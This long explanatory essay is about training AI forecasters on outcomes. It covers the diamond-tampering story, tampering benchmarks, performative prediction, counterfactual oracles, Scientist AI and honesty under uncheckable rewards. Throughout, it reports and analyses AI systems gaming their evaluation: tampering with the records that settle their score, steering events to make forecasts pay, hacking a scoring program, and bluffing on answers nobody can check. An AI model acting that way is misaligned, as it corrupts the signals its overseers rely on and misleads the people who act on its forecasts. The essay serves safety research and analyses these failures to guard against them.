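A developer could train this predictor entirely on outcomes, using the camera's later footage as labels, with no human opinion involved. The predictor could become extremely accurate, but its accuracy would be about the footage rather than the diamond.

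But the predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious method is to train it on simple cases where people know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones.

They object to this method because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One puts what the predictor has worked out into plain language, and the other reports what a person watching the video would conclude. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and different answers when the video is misleading. If the people labelling the simple cases make even a few mistakes, training favours the second reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes. Training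 on human answers therefore has the same problem as training on approval.

A follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, explores another approach, looking inside the predictor for signs that it predicts a diamond on camera for a different reason than usual.

### Testing for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond story into an early test for language models. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short Python program in which a "vault" contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and the program then measures how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed list of contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just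 as hard. Other lines have already changed the code that reports shininess and prints the list, so all three measurements come out positive.

The training data includes 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 harder ones where tampering sometimes occurs. All three measurements are positive in half of the harder programs, and the diamond is gone in one in five of those. A model that learned to predict the measurements perfectly would be wrong about the diamond in all of the cases where it is gone but the measurements are positive.

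The task is to turn such a model into a detector that tells real diamonds from fake ones, without showing it the truth about the harder programs. This is difficult because "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements are positive" fit the simple programs equally well. Another dataset has stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. In some of them, the AI forges a bank's website to fool the auditor.

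The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers planted the tampering by hand instead of training an AI that might learn to tamper, so the benchmark tests whether a method can detect tampering, not how often an AI would try it.

### When an answerer could do the same

An answerer can only interfere with a record that is still open when it answers. It also needs the means to act, such as a tool that can place trades or edit a web page, or people who act on its answers. The model in *Future-as-Label* had neither opportunity, because its events were over and it could only read. An agent that forecasts tomorrow's events and can also send emails is in a different position. (A published forecast can also change the event itself through people's reactions, without any tampering.)

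If an answerer tampered successfully during training, the usual update would reinforce the tampering. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and seven of eight responses correctly forecast 30%. The eighth edits the page that the resolver will consult to show "yes", and forecasts 100%. The label is now 1 for all eight. The tamperer's Brier penalty is 0 and the others' is 0.49. Relative to the group average, the tamperer gets an advantage of +0.43 and each correct forecast gets −0.06.

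A gambler gains most by overturning a favourite, because shares in the underdog are cheap, whereas an answerer gains by making the record more predictable. If r is the chance that the record will show a "yes", the best possible forecast has an expected penalty of r(1 − r). For the event above, r is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.21. If an attempt to fix the record works only one time in five, trying for a "yes" raises r to 0.44 and the penalty to about 0.25, so it backfires. Trying for a "no" lowers r to 0.24 and the penalty to 0.18. An answerer with limited power would therefore do best by securing the result most people already expected, and such tampering would attract less suspicion than a sudden warm spell in Paris.

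AI agents have already interfered with their own evaluation, in a July 2026 incident that the evaluation organisation METR described the following month.

### Protecting the record

Comparing several measurements exposes crude tampering, as a comparison with neighbouring weather stations did in Paris. If a contract settled on the middle reading of three stations, heating one of them would have little effect. Polymarket instead switched its Paris bets to a single sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, which could be tampered with in the same way.

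The measurements have to be independent in practice, too. Chainlink takes the middle value across several data providers, each of which covers many exchanges. Moving the price on the largest exchange can still be enough to manipulate the result, because traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges quickly bring the others into line. Christiano and colleagues also recommend independent sensors for the vault, but worry that a capable enough AI could fool them all, and that having to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own AI is already a dangerous situation.

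Some prediction markets are looking for better data. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that the exchange Kalshi will use the Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather contracts. Gil points out that people have very little control over the weather, but somebody may have needed to control only one thermometer in Paris to change how a bet settled.

Averaging over time helps against brief interference, and it would work for temperatures as well as Bitcoin prices. A ten-minute spike of 4°C can set a day's maximum, but it raises the day's average by less than 0.03°C. Averaging doesn't help against a lasting change, such as a rewritten article.

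The safest way to train the answerer is to give it no way to change the record that determines its score. Developers can use events that are already over, save the sources before the answerer sees the question, and give it read-only tools. They can't do all of this with an assistant whose users act on its advice, but they can leave the outcomes of that advice out of its training, so that changing a record doesn't improve its score.

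Good resolution criteria name the source that settles the question, which makes it harder to keep that source secret. Dai and colleagues mention randomising a contract's closing time as another way to discourage late attempts to move the price. A developer could also pick one of several acceptable sources at random after the event. An answerer would then not know which record to change, but when the sources disagree, the label would depend on which one was picked.

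## A forecaster whose published probability changes the event

An answerer can change the event it forecasts, even without tampering with any record, if people act on the forecast. Researchers call this performative prediction, and a bank run is a common example. A depositor who reads that a run is likely has good reason to withdraw money before everyone else does, and if enough depositors do this, the run happens.

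Suppose a newspaper prints an AI's probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers react in such a way that

chance of a run = 0.1 + 0.8p

Printing 0% leaves the chance at 10%, and printing 100% raises it to 90%. The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted, is 50%. Because the chance moves with the forecast, the usual proof that honesty scores best doesn't apply here. The expected Brier score works out as

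(p − chance)² + chance × (1 − chance) = 0.25 − 0.6 × (p − 0.5)²

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Lower scores are better, so the one correct forecast has the worst expected score. Publishing 0% or 100% is wrong by ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the expected score, but it makes the outcome much easier to predict, which subtracts 0.16.

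Printing 0% and printing 100% score the same, although the first nearly prevents the run and the second nearly guarantees it. If the chance of a run were two points higher at every forecast, printing 100% would score 0.08 and printing 0% would score 0.12, so the forecaster would get a better Brier score by causing the run.

The log score has the same problem in a milder form. Its penalty for misplaced certainty has no limit, so the forecaster does best by publishing about 4% or 96% rather than 0% or 100%. The event's real chance is then about 13% or 87%, respectively.

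People do move towards predictions about themselves, though less than these depositors did. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI never adjusted its policy to them, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

### How far the best report strays

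The problem in the bank example can arise even when a forecaster has much less influence than the newspaper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case with a mild reaction and a single self-consistent forecast in which some other report scores better.

Take a newspaper with fewer readers, where the chance of a run is 0.56 + 0.2p and the self-consistent forecast is 70%. Raising the forecast by a small amount d above 70% changes the expected Brier score by

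0.6d² − 0.08d

The squared term is mostly the penalty for being wrong, and the other term is the gain from making the run more certain. When d is small, its square is even smaller, so a slight exaggeration always improves the score. The report that scores best is about 77%, which makes the real chance about 71%.

If the reaction is smooth and has no special structure, a best report between 0% and 100% is almost never self-consistent. It can be by coincidence, if the forecast has no influence at exactly that point or if the report is 50%, where a tiny shift doesn't make the event any more predictable. Even then, 50% can be the worst report, as it is for the first bank. A forecast of 0% or 100% that makes itself completely true is self-consistent, and no other report can do better.

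Oesterheld and colleagues also limit the damage. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best report satisfies

|p − chance| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|

where L is the most that the chance can move for each point the forecast moves. With L at 0.2, the error can't exceed ten points. With the first bank's 0.8, the bound allows 40 points, although the actual error is only ten because no forecast can go past 0% or 100%.

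A different scoring rule can shrink the error as far as the designer wants, at least for yes-or-no questions. The repaired rules grow exponentially with the forecast. If q is the chance of the event, one of them has an expected score (higher is better) of

e^(Kp) × (1/K + q − p)

With K set to 100, the best report for the first bank is 54%, and the real chance is then 53.2%. But the penalty for the same misreport is 17 million times as large when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained this way would learn a lot about some probabilities and hardly anything about others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has similarly lopsided penalties, and that no proper rule achieves this accuracy with three or more possible outcomes.

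Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests fining the forecaster instead. The forecaster gets a fixed payment, and an audit imposes a fine that grows with the distance between its report and the true probability. This removes the reward for moving the event. But the auditor then has to know the true probability, at least roughly, which makes the forecaster less necessary. Chan also points out that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

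### Predictions that decide who gets treated

A prediction can do harm even when the forecaster doesn't seek influence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

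These invented figures, for two groups of equal size, show how this looks in the data:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, survival | 60% (treated) | 60% (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour, survival | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |
| Chance that a survivor had a better forecast than a non-survivor, counting ties as half | 60% | 71% |

The bottom row is the measure of discrimination that medical researchers commonly use to check a model, and it has improved because the model's advice killed people. A calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model still predicts 40% survival where the rate is now 20%. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 20%, which is self-consistent, and the check will no longer reveal the problem. The expected Brier score will then have improved from 0.24 to 0.20.

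Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple case with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. They prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not affected how patients fare, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. They recommend testing such models by randomly choosing which caregivers get access to them and comparing their patients' outcomes.

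The radiotherapy case is made up, but doctors do withhold treatment based on predictions. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect aggressive treatment to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite this as real practice but don't show that it has harmed anyone.

The danger is clearest after cardiac arrest. Most deaths among resuscitated patients follow a decision to withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, according to *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026). Once doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was right.

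Goetze and colleagues studied 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. Doctors had tested the eye reflexes of 29 of these patients in the first week and found them missing in five, a recognised sign of a poor prognosis. If doctors had withdrawn life support because of that sign alone, all five patients would have died, and the predictions would have looked correct.

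The study supports the guidelines' advice to combine several signs, since no patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome. The researchers had excluded 39 patients because life support was withdrawn early, and these patients' test results resembled those of patients who did badly. So self-fulfilling prophecies are probably not the main reason these tests look accurate, although the study can't rule them out. The review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions documented exceptions in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation, and the patients survived and recovered well.

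Old predictions can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to deny an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improves enough to save these patients, the records won't show it, because none of them receive the treatment. An answerer trained on those records would learn from correct outcome labels that such patients die.

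### Scoring only hidden forecasts

Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads, which keeps the scored forecasts from influencing the events they predict. The forecaster answers every question, and a random draw then decides whether anyone gets to read the answer. If the answer stays hidden, a simple program scores it by comparing it with the outcome.

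Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% when the newspaper prints no forecast. On hidden days the forecaster can't affect depositors, so the ordinary proof applies and its best report is 10%. It doesn't know in advance which days are hidden, so it reports 10% every day.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes this in machine-learning terms. The developer trains the forecaster on correct answers that it did not help produce, continues training for as long as the system is in use, and picks the training questions at random after the forecaster has answered. Any question might turn out to be a training question, so the forecaster can't behave well only during training.

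If the scheme hides one forecast in ten, it needs ten thousand questions to produce a thousand labels, and the newspaper has no forecast to print on the hidden days. Hiding more forecasts speeds up the learning but makes the service less useful.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes a world where nobody reads the forecast, which is not the world its reader is in. When the newspaper prints 10%, the chance of a run rises to 18%, and a depositor needs the 18% figure. This is a fair complaint about accuracy, but printing the self-consistent 50% would have raised the chance of a run to 50%, so the bank's customers are better off with the inaccurate 10%.

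Dai lists further problems that the scheme doesn't solve. The forecaster might predict that a hostile party will take over its training signal, and give answers that please that party. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than a low penalty on the current question. In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the program that computes the score is a physical machine, which a capable system could try to hack. Paul Christiano replied that training would not push the system towards hacking it. Dai came to think that the design needs a forecaster that acts as if it couldn't affect the label even when it could, which is rather unnatural.

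### Scoring forecasters against each other

People can also ask for a separate forecast for each way they might respond. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 40% if the central bank makes an emergency loan and 80% if it does nothing. A forecast for "if you make the loan" can't change the response, because the response is already part of the question.

The forecaster can still affect which option the central bank takes. If it reports honestly, the bank makes the loan and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If it claims that the loan would lead to a 90% chance of a run, the bank does nothing and the score improves to 0.16, because whether a run happens is then easier to predict. Since the bank never makes the loan, nobody finds out that the claim about it was false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses an example of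 this kind, in which only the forecast for the rejected option is false.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes asking two forecasters and scoring each by how far it beats the other. For each option, the central bank believes the more favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters exaggerate the danger of the loan. The central bank does nothing, and both do equally well, so each scores zero. If one of them switched to the honest 40%, the bank would make the loan and the honest forecaster would win by 0.25, the square of its rival's 50-point error. Exaggeration is therefore unstable, because either forecaster would gain by being honest. A forecaster also gains nothing by making the event easier to predict, because that helps both equally.

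Hudson proves that with this scoring, the central bank chooses the option it would prefer if it knew the true chances, and gets an honest forecast for that option. No other kind of scoring achieves this, unless it treats some outcomes as better than others. Honest forecasts about options are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

The idea also works on the newspaper. If it prints the average of two forecasts, p₁ and p₂, the first forecaster's expected lead is

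0.2 × [(p₂ − 0.5)² − (p₁ − 0.5)²]

so its best report is 50%, whatever the other one says. The uncertainty that made 0% and 100% attractive has dropped out of the formula.

Hudson's proofs assume that both forecasters have the same information, which is a serious limitation. If one of them knows much more about what happens when the central bank does nothing, it can expect to win by more in that case, so it again has a reason to discourage the loan. The options also need to be detailed enough, because a forecaster that can't affect the choice between "loan" and "no loan" might still affect the size of the loan.

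Hudson trained models in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes, designed to reward influence. Under ordinary scoring, a model became better at predicting the outcome of the option people chose and much worse at predicting the outcomes of the others, and the benefit to its users stopped growing early. Under joint scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. This was true even when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model, so the forecasters may not need exactly equal information.

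### Reporting a range

Asking for a self-consistent forecast does not determine which forecast to publish if there are several. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version of the bank run, the readers' reaction follows a curve instead of a straight line, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A forecaster could honestly publish either 10% or 90%, and its expected Brier score would be the same.

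Heitzig would take this choice away from the forecaster by having it report a range of probabilities, set by a rule that people fix in advance. The範囲 must be the smallest one that meets two conditions. It must include the event's probability if the forecaster gives no answer, and it must include any probability that results when readers settle on a number or a narrower range within it.

When higher forecasts never lower the chance, and a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to its individual numbers, the calculation is simple. It starts from the no-answer baseline and repeatedly works out what would happen if people heard the latest figure. For the first bank, with a baseline of 10%, this gives

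10% → 18% → 24.4% → 29.5% → … → 50%

and the answer is "10% to 50%". A reader who takes the lowest figure brings about an 18% chance of a run, and one who takes the highest brings about 50%, so neither can prove the forecast wrong. If the forecast had no influence, the range would shrink to a single number.

A depositor learns little from "10% to 50%", and publishing that range still changes the chance of a run. If readers take the middle of the range, 30%, the chance rises to 34%, compared with 10% if the newspaper had printed nothing. Heitzig accepts this because people consult forecasters in order to act on the forecasts, and the proposal only aims to remove the forecaster's discretion.

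The designer still has to choose between versions of the rule, though they can do so before anyone asks a question. In Heitzig's main example, a startup's chance of success depends on what its investors read, and 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent. The basic version of the rule starts from a baseline of 40% and finds only the 10% answer. Another version includes all three and reports a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be very useful.

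The rule also needs an estimate of how people would react to each answer the forecaster might give, but outcomes show only the reaction to the answer it gave. A developer can use an ordinary proper scoring rule to train a separate model to make these estimates, as long as the training doesn't reward that model for which range the rule selects.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a programme to build "Scientist AI", a system that predicts without having goals of its own. The programme's paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concedes that self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem even for a system that only tries to be correct, because when several forecasts would each come true if published, the system effectively chooses among them.

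*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by splitting the job in two. A "Predictor" answers questions such as "what is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints 30%?" Each question has one correct answer, 34% in this case, so the Predictor does not have to choose among self-consistent forecasts. A separate program, the "Scaffold", decides what to print. It looks for a forecast that would still be correct once printed. If there are several, it picks one using written criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can choose the forecast that comes closest.

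The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with not answering. For the first bank, publishing 50% would raise the odds of a run ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. A cautious threshold would block that forecast, leaving the chance of a run at 10%.

This is probably the best result for the bank, but it means the public gets no forecast on the questions where forecasts matter most. Choosing by predicted harm also works better for bank runs, which almost nobody wants, than for elections. If either of two candidates would win once the newspaper called them the favourite, choosing the "least harmful" forecast is a political judgment, even if people write it down openly. Heitzig offers the range as a criterion for this step that leaves no decision to make on the day, though the Scaffold was designed to publish a single answer.

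### Does training on past events remove the incentive?

A forecast can't change an event that is already over, so training on past events doesn't reward influence. Whether this also makes a model safe to publish is disputed, because the same training could produce either a model that tries to state what will happen or one that tries to find the number with the best expected score. The two give identical answers on settled events. In the newspaper example, the first would look for 50%, while the second would print 0% or 100%. The two "reporters" in the diamond story posed a similar problem.

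Oesterheld and colleagues give a reason to expect the harmless model. A system trained only on historical data may never learn to account for the effects of its forecasts. If it can still predict how people will react, it will keep adjusting its forecast to match their reactions, and can settle only on a self-consistent one. If there are several such forecasts, it has no preference among them, and which one it reaches depends on accidents such as its starting point.

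The same holds if a developer retrains on live results but treats each round's outcomes as given. If the newspaper prints 10% and runs then happen 18% of the time, the retrained model forecasts 18%, and after ten rounds its forecast is within five points of 50%. This process doesn't reward the model for influencing events, but the hospital's retraining worked the same way and settled on a forecast that left the wrong patients untreated.

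Bengio and colleagues add an argument from rarity. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to make many errors that fit together, such as underestimating the same danger again and again. They argue that very few of the possible models at any given level of accuracy do this, and prove that

chance of a dangerous model ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of accuracy before training, and C is how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a model for its effects on the world. They give reasons for thinking that both numbers are small, but they have not measured either.

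Hudson lists several ways influence could still arise. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It would then start using influence as soon as it had any. A model trained on history might also generalise to this behaviour once it has evidence that people are reading its forecasts. In the discussion under Dai's post, Evan Hubinger argued that models that optimise for more than the current question may be simpler, and therefore easier for training to find, even if training never rewards them for doing so. Dai doubted Hubinger's argument because optimising for later questions should lower the model's score on the current one, so training would gradually remove the tendency.

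Hubinger's point about simplicity also challenges the argument from rarity. "Print whatever will score best" is a short rule, and a model that followed it would make thousands of errors that fit together. Such models could be rare among all possible models but common among those that training finds. Bengio and colleagues allow for this through C, so the disagreement is about how large C is.

In a simulation, Hudson trained models to manipulate, then continued the training with the reward for influence switched off, which is comparable to training only on past events. Manipulation declined, but more slowly and less completely than when two differing forecasts from the same model competed. In another check, pretraining the models on historical data made no major difference to the main results. This is a little evidence that training on past data reduces manipulation without eliminating it,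 and that a model that starts out on past data can still learn to manipulate if later training rewards influence. These models were tiny and learned to manipulate from explicit rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether a capable model would begin to use influence after training on past events alone.

A developer can also reward influence by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines population-based training, in which many models learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. This copying can reward a model for changing its own data even if no single update does. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release, although that is a very natural way to pick a model. If a newspaper tried two versions in different cities and kept the one with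 the better Brier score, it would keep the one that printed 0% or 100%.

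## Questions that no later event settles

Bengio and colleagues' Predictor has to estimate how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed an estimate of 30%. If the newspaper prints something else, nobody learns whether the Predictor's answer of 34% was right. People would like to ask an AI many questions of this kind, but outcome-based training can't train it on them directly.

### What Alice says and what she thinks

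In 2020 Paul Christiano, who later helped write the diamond story, illustrated the difficulty by describing a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. A developer can wait for Alice to speak, compare her words with the prediction and train the model on the difference. To predict her words well, the model may need to infer what she is thinking. But nobody can observe her thoughts directly, so the developer can't use the same method to train the model to report them.

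Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other things they have already checked. He also counts information that a model provides by transfer, which means that the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers this one correctly. Everything else is inaccessible. These are some of his pairs, reworded:

| Easier to check | Harder to check |
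|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What does my bank statement show? | How much money do I have? |
| Will the machine fail tomorrow? | Does this part have hidden damage? |
| Do people find this argument convincing? | Is the argument correct? |
| What will happen tomorrow? | What will happen in a year? |

The last pair depends on transfer. A model that has learned to predict the next day might also predict the next year, and Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether it would. (The evidence on long-range forecasts is still thin.)

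Suppose the developer starts rewarding answers about Alice's thoughts. Without a label, the developer can only reward answers that sound plausible and fit what people already know. A model could do well by stating what it has worked out about Alice, or by predicting which answer its trainers will reward, whatever the question. The developer has a record of every reward to check those predictions against, so a model that is good at predicting people can learn to make them.

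If Alice tells everyone she likes her job, but the model has detected signs that she is miserable, trainers who have only heard what she says may give a higher reward for "she is happy". A truthful model and a reward-seeking model differ only where the trainers can't check, like the two "reporters" in the diamond story, and there the reward-seeking model gets at least as much reward. Training may also produce the reward-seeking model more easily, because replacing the question asked with "which answer will be rewarded?" is simple, while putting the model's internal information into words requires extra machinery.

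Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by running experiments with easily measured results. Its sales figures might look excellent while its code became impossible to maintain and its customers lost patience. An AI that could give good advice only about measurable results would neglect the same things.

### Christiano's doubts and his readers' replies

Christiano called his argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance of getting around it. One possibility is that the reward-seeking model wastes computation, since it has to compute first what is true and then what to say. If honest answers earned as much reward, a model that reported the truth directly would need less computation. But he saw no good way to use this, because training that favoured models that used less computation over simpler ones would probably produce less capable models. He also hoped that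 weak models would start out honest and that developers could use each version to help check the next.

One reader objected that transfer is little help if nobody can tell whether it has worked. A developer who gets a truthful answer about Alice's thoughts has no more reason to trust it than to trust a false one. Christiano answered that he had meant only transfer that yields correct answers, or at least real evidence about them. That fixes the definition, but the developer still can't tell which kind of transfer has taken place.

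Another reply was more hopeful, because people's reasoning seems to hold up when they think about a problem for longer than anyone can supervise, and AI systems may inherit this. The main danger would then be an AI that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal. A third reader was more pessimistic than Christiano, and expected any method of getting at inaccessible information to reduce performance or create a new way for things to go wrong.

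### Calibration on other kinds of question

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B, the small model they had trained on news questions, on three standard benchmarks without giving it any articles to read. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro test reasoning across academic subjects. Training on news questions had improved the model's calibration on all three. The researchers suggest using the improved calibration to reduce made-up answers, for example by replacing any answer the model gives less than a 10% chance with "I do not know".

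The improvement may come from the model becoming less confident in general. If a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, on both news and science, training on news that lowers its confidence to 60% will also fix its calibration on science, even if it learns no science. Forecasting skill seems to transfer less well, since training on open-ended questions did not improve the same family of models on yes-or-no questions.

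Lower confidence would probably carry over to questions about Alice's thoughts. But these benchmarks can't distinguish a truthful model from a reward-seeking one, because every question has a known answer and both models would try to give it.

### A bug can be proved, but its absence can't

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case where only one of two answers can be checked. A model reads a short computer program and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to give an input that makes the program fail, and a checker can confirm the failure by running the program on that input. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because a program that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one.

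One of their programs is meant to find a given term of a sequence that rises in equal steps, but the researchers had changed a 1 to a 2 in its formula. For the fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the program returns 7 instead of 9, so that input is a counterexample that proves the bug. Before reward training, the model gave a valid counterexample in three of eight attempts.

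The reward pays b whenever the model says "correct", since the checker can't tell whether it is. It pays r for a valid counterexample and nothing for an invalid one. Calling a buggy program correct is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the checker accepts a share p of the model's counterexamples on buggy programs, looking for the bug pays p × r on average. Training compares answers to the same question, so honesty should survive when

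p × r / b > 1

For one of the code models, p was 0.735, so the reward for a counterexample must be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Otherwise, the model will learn to bluff.

The researchers tested this in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics problems. In the puzzles, the model had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. In the mathematics problems, the safe answer was "I don't know", and a collapse meant that the model had stopped trying. The table gives the values of p × r / b on either side of the change in five of the conditions:

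| Task | Starting p | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic puzzles, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse in any of the seven conditions. Each entry rests on one to four runs, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

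Some runs that started with a ratio just below 1 avoided collapse because the models improved during training. On the easier logic puzzles, all four runs at 0.95 became much less honest at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. Meanwhile, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1. In a control version, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting model's success rate, so getting better at the puzzles did not increase the reward. Every control run with a ratio below 1 collapsed.

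Raising the reward for counterexamples doesn't always help. Half of the programs were correct, and what the models learned from the buggy half also affected how they classified the correct half. With the ratio at 3, the two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct at the end of training, down from 80% and 74%. The one run that removed correct programs from training did worse, and its model soon classified every correct program as buggy.

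The researchers also examined the internal activity of the models that had collapsed on the easier logic puzzles. Before reward training, they had fitted a simple classifier to this activity to distinguish statements that followed from the rules from those that didn't. After the collapse, the classifier still scored the statement that followed from the rules higher in 92–99% of pairs. The models' answers no longer reflected a distinction that their internal activity still represented, much as Christiano feared. The shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings had similarly claimed that products had features it could still identify as missing.

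This is good evidence that the reward for an uncheckable answer can determine whether a model stays honest. Like the evidence from the calibration tests, though, it comes only from questions with known answers, because the researchers needed to know the truth to measure honesty. They had planted the bugs themselves, and in the logic puzzles they could check both answers but deliberately left one unchecked.

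A developer working with real software would have trouble even calculating the ratio. If the checker rejects a counterexample, the model may have missed a real bug, or there may have been none to find. The developer could estimate p from planted bugs, but real ones may be harder to find. If p were 0.4 on real bugs instead of 0.735, the reward for a counterexample would have to be 2.5 times the reward for a bluff, and setting it at 1.5 times would teach the model to bluff on programs with real bugs.

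### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A conditional question such as "If the central bank raises interest rates in March, will unemployment exceed 5% by December?" gets a label only if the bank raises rates. Prediction markets have to refund all bets when the condition fails, which is one reason Alexander gives for their slow progress with such questions.

Even when a conditional forecast gets a label, it may not answer the question people care about. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to introduce a mandate when an outbreak is bad, so a forecaster may expect more deaths if there is a mandate while believing that the mandate saves lives.

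Suppose severe and mild waves of an epidemic are equally likely, and a mask rule would prevent a fifth of the deaths in either kind. The government introduces the rule in 90% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones.

| | Deaths with the rule | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Mild wave | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Average in the cases where it happens | 148,000 | 65,000 |
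| Average if everything else stays the same | 100,000 | 125,000 |

A model trained on outcomes would learn to forecast 148,000 deaths with the mask rule and 65,000 without it. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a minister who took the difference as the effect of masks would conclude that they kill 83,000 people. The rule saves 25,000 lives on average. Finding that effect requires comparing each wave with the same wave under a different policy. Only one of the two happens, so there is no outcome label for the effect.

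Karger and colleagues would ask what happens if the government introduces the rule immediately, whatever the state of the outbreak. This clarifies the question but doesn't supply a label. Alexander suggests adding more conditions instead. Asking separately about severe and mild waves reveals the benefit of masks in the table. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The approach also fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters.

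### Replaying a game and an epidemic

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what the conditional questions meant. In November 2026 Alexander reported that the institute's experts expected gradual improvement but still considered AI worse at such questions than top superforecasters. To measure this ability better, they planned to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. A player can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, so researchers can see what would have happened otherwise. In 2017 IARPA, the agency behind the Good Judgment Project's tournament, had proposed scoring human forecasters on replayed simulations.

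Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) carried out the plan in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilisations. They paused each game at turn 60, then continued it 1,000 times with different random events. If a city fell in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, its true chance of falling was 30%, and the researchers could compare a forecast with that number. This removes most of the noise of a single outcome and makes forecasts of rare events testable.

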